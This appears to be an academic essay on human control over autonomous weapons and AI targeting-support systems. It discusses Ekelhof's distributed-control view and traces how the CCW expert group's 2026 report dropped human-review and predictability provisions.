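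The US Army was soon pursuing proposals of that kind. Schwarz describes ATLAS, an Army programme for ground vehicles that aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. It gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. ATLAS is a tool for phase five, but by 2025 Bode had cited AI decision-support systems in earlier phases as well. The three most reported cases were Maven and the systems used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

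There is little public evidence on these systems. Bode relies heavily on journalism for how armed forces use them, including Bloomberg's February 2024 report on Maven and an April 2024 investigation by *+972 Magazine* of Lavender, an Israeli system used in the bombing of Gaza. She gives no figures for how many targets the software proposed or how often people rejected them. She considers the reported cases representative of wider practice, which is difficult to check. Her account of the risks is better supported because it also draws on research into how people work with automation. People tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgment and to prefer action to inaction, and faster systems leave them less time to think.

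Bode concludes that people and AI now share a "decision-making space" in which control does not run only from people to AI. She defines human agency as the capacity to understand a situation, deliberate about it and act in a way that ensures responsibility. When analysts share their thinking with software, this affects all three abilities, and not always as the armed forces intended.

Ekelhof's definition spreads control across individuals "and sometimes technologies", which raises the question of whether control is still human when technologies hold part of it. In the F-16 strike it clearly is, because the computer that times the release doesn't influence which compound the bomb hits or why anyone thinks the compound is military. Software that proposes the compound is different, because the people who approve the target may know little about it beyond what the software has shown them. If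 the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same output, their three approvals amount to one check, and a single error in that output could defeat a process that looks well distributed.

Ekelhof answers that software can also strengthen human control. Analysts could watch only a small part of the footage, so a program that finds the relevant minutes may leave them better informed. This is plausible when they can check the video themselves, but less so when the software combines thousands of data points into a score that nobody can reconstruct. Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to recognise the snow behind the wolves. A user who saw only the label would have had no reason to doubt it.

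A reasonable test of human control is whether the people in the process have enough time, and some independent source of information, to find out that the software is wrong. If they do, control remains human even though machines do much of the work. This test would also tighten Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule, which lets a program suggest targets as long as a person chooses among them. They also ask that operators be able to understand the reasons for the program's suggestions, but an explanation from the same system is not an independent check. Ekelhof's definition covers both an analyst who can reopen the video and one who sees only a score, and it sets no limit on how much control can be given to technology.

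## Distributed control in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

In April 2016, before she published her argument about the targeting cycle, Ekelhof gave a presentation on human control in the targeting process to an informal CCW meeting of experts. Several governments later made similar arguments. She may have influenced them, but defence ministries already had targeting doctrine and employed the people who apply it, so the similarity is weak evidence that she did. Her clearest contribution to the talks came in 2020, when she was at UNIDIR, writing for delegates.

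### The life cycle and the targeting cycle

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the GGE in 2018, set out the stages at which people deal with a weapon: political direction before development; research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, training, command and control; use and abort; and assessment after use.

That August, Britain developed the idea in a working paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, about "human control over weapon development and targeting cycles". Britain argued that people influence a weapon's behaviour at many points and that states should consider these points together. In March 2019 Australia described its own "system of control", in which law, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures each add a layer. Both governments offered these accounts partly as reassurance that a well-run military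 already has much of the control that critics demand.

Later that year Russia and the United States objected to references to human control, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The guiding principle that states adopted in 2019 instead uses the term "human-machine interaction", and allows states to implement it "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". The interaction should ensure that use of the weapon complies with international law, and its extent depends on the context and the weapon's capabilities. The principle does not name a stage at which a person must be involved, which probably made it easier for states to accept.

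A weapon's life cycle runs from the decision to develop it through design and testing to use, whereas the targeting cycle follows an operation, and a staff may repeat it many times with weapons that already exist. Almost everything Ekelhof described fits into the last three of Gill's stages. For a weapon designed to attack radars, engineers test during the life cycle whether its sensor can tell a military radar from a weather radar, and planners decide during the targeting cycle whether to send it near an airport. Planners can still send a well-tested weapon to the wrong place, and even careful planners cannot allow for a sensor fault they don't know about. A state that claims control "across the life cycle" may therefore mean little more than that it tests its weapons properly.

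Ekelhof's work at UNIDIR focused on the decisions that armed forces make. She and Giacomo Persi Paoli wrote *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020), which explains to diplomats what people decide at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. Their *Swarm Robotics* (2020) covers groups of robots that coordinate with each other. Swarms pose a problem for anyone who wants human control over each weapon, because a person may instruct the group and leave the robots to divide the tasks.

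In June 2020 the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues. It sorted practical control measures into three kinds: limits on the weapon, such as its types of target and how long it operates; limits on the environment, such as keeping civilians away; and arrangements for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. Planners would settle many of these measures before launch, so the report is compatible with Ekelhof's view that earlier decisions can provide control. Unlike her definition, it also specifies what those decisions should cover.

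### Who should set the limits

Nearly every state in the talks accepts that people must have some control, but they disagree about whether international rules should specify it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but said each state should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the meeting. Russia also said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

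The United States likewise holds that humanitarian law already provides a framework. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters on the September session that Washington favoured guidelines over a treaty and had the support of Russia, India and Turkey. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), a Korean broadcaster's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation.

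Distributed control suits this position because a government can point to its lawyers, planners and commanders and say that they already apply the law. At the same preparatory meeting, Austria answered that states need legal clarity and should avoid many different national interpretations. If each government decides for itself which stages of control are enough, one government cannot easily say that another's control is inadequate.

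In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces would adopt them and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

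The only objects the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets because of their use, location or purpose, and can quickly lose that status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but goes back to carrying passengers before the strike. The proposed rule would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets for which an early decision to attack is more likely to still be sound when the weapon strikes.

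Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. The coalition also wants the measures that help users understand a weapon to be legally required.

These demands are compatible with distributed control. Several of the people who design weapons and plan attacks would have to carry out a ban on certain targets. The disagreement is over whether they should follow a common rule or their own government's policy.

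Support for negotiating such a rule has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Backing the draft as a starting point does not commit a state to the ICRC's additions. The May 2025 version, which the 42 states supported, limited the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, as the ICRC pointed out. The July 2026 draft no longer had that limit, and it did not ban weapons that target people.

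### From the 2024 draft to the September 2026 report

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises an early version as prohibiting weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In the December 2025 version, he moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move suggested a duty that went beyond restating existing law.

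By July 2026 the draft required human judgement and control, with four practical measures for carrying this out. The ICRC wanted states to keep all four because they set out what armed forces should do. It also wanted to keep the provisions on testing in realistic and variable conditions. The July text thus covered both cycles, with provisions on how states develop a weapon and how they use it.

Much of this was dropped in the final week. On 3 September In den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. He also sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland already calls his revised text a minimum basis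 and warns against further cuts.

Further cuts followed. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news weekly, compared the June text with the final report and found that these provisions had gone:

| Provision in the June 2026 text | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works. | Life cycle: design and testing. Targeting cycle: assessment. |
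| States may not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they cannot use lawfully. | Life cycle: development and procurement. |
| States must review changes that affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. | Life cycle: modification. |
| Nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. | Targeting cycle: choice of weapon, approval and execution. |
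| A limit applies to the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. | Targeting cycle: planning and execution. |
| The weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission parameters without human action or approval. | Targeting cycle: execution, after launch. |

Yu adds that states also deleted a requirement for human review before an attack on targets selected by AI. Anonymous sources told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Russia led the rewriting in the last 15 hours, each with about ten legal experts in a closed room. The American and Russian foreign ministries did not respond to the newspaper. Other states had objected openly. Israel argued on 2 September that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the available information, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of using it. The United States called the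 same provision redundant. Austria replied that the provision had been in the text for years without objection and fully reflected existing law.

The loss of the last two provisions in the table matters most for distributed control, because they would have connected what people decided before launch to what the weapon could do afterwards. Armed forces can still impose such limits themselves, and humanitarian law may often require them to, but the report no longer states them.

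The GGE adopted its non-binding report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and that it specifies how people exercise them. It also lists measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects in different circumstances. His summary does not tie control to any one phase of targeting.

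Earlier drafts had used the phrase "human judgement and control". The report changes this to "control and human judgement", and delegates argued about the change because "human" might no longer apply to "control". According to Hankyoreh 21, Portugal and Pakistan wanted the older wording, which made clear that the control had to be human. Like the new wording, Ekelhof's definition leaves room for control that is not human, because it lets technologies hold part of the control.

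In 2025, Pakistan drew a useful distinction between judgement and control. *Judgement* means deciding the legal questions: whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the force has taken feasible precautions. *Control* is the power to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack, or by setting the weapon's area, duration and targets. In a planned strike, staff can do much of the judging in phases two to four of the targeting cycle, but someone must still be able to act on those judgements in phase five if the facts change.

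Türkiye stated a narrower reading of the report before the GGE adopted it. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In her view, a weapon may also act autonomously within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. Ekelhof's account of the F-16 strike supports the delegate's point about constant control, but it does not show that authorising parameters is enough when the weapon has yet to find its target.

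### Which systems the definition covers

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch recorded that a system's capability determines whether it fits this description, whatever its designers intended it for.

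He also recorded an understanding that bears on the ambiguity of "select". The definition distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a general class of them. People planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack may determine a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. If they approve only a class, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The definition therefore covers the weapon that searches for any radar of a certain type, but may not cover one sent against a formation that planners had already chosen. The view that planners can select a target is similar to Ekelhof's, but the record does not attribute the understanding to her.

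An AI decision-support system that only proposes targets falls outside this definition, because people decide what to do with its output and it does not engage anything itself. Software that drafts a target list would therefore fall outside it, however little time staff spend checking the list. According to Yu, the *Washington Post* reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. If people decided on the attacks, this use would also be outside the definition. The deleted requirement for human review of targets selected by AI would have come closer to addressing the problem Ekelhof raised in 2018.

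The answer changes when software passes its results to an autonomous weapon. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) points out that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, since the battery can fire without it. The newer wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a program may analyse the data and a weapon elsewhere may attack, and the combination can change from one strike to the next.

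Sari concluded that equipment might count as part of a weapon merely because it could feed information into a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review its legality. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. The same decision-support program may therefore fall within the definition when it supplies information to an autonomous weapon, although it falls outside when it advises people.

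### The choice before the Review Conference

The GGE's report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 endorse its elements and decide how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that more discussion without one would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

The GGE drew up its elements without prejudging the nature of any instrument, so the report leaves open whether future rules would be legally binding. Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Negotiators could still restore the safeguards that states removed in September, but the CCW works by consensus, so the governments that objected to them could block this.
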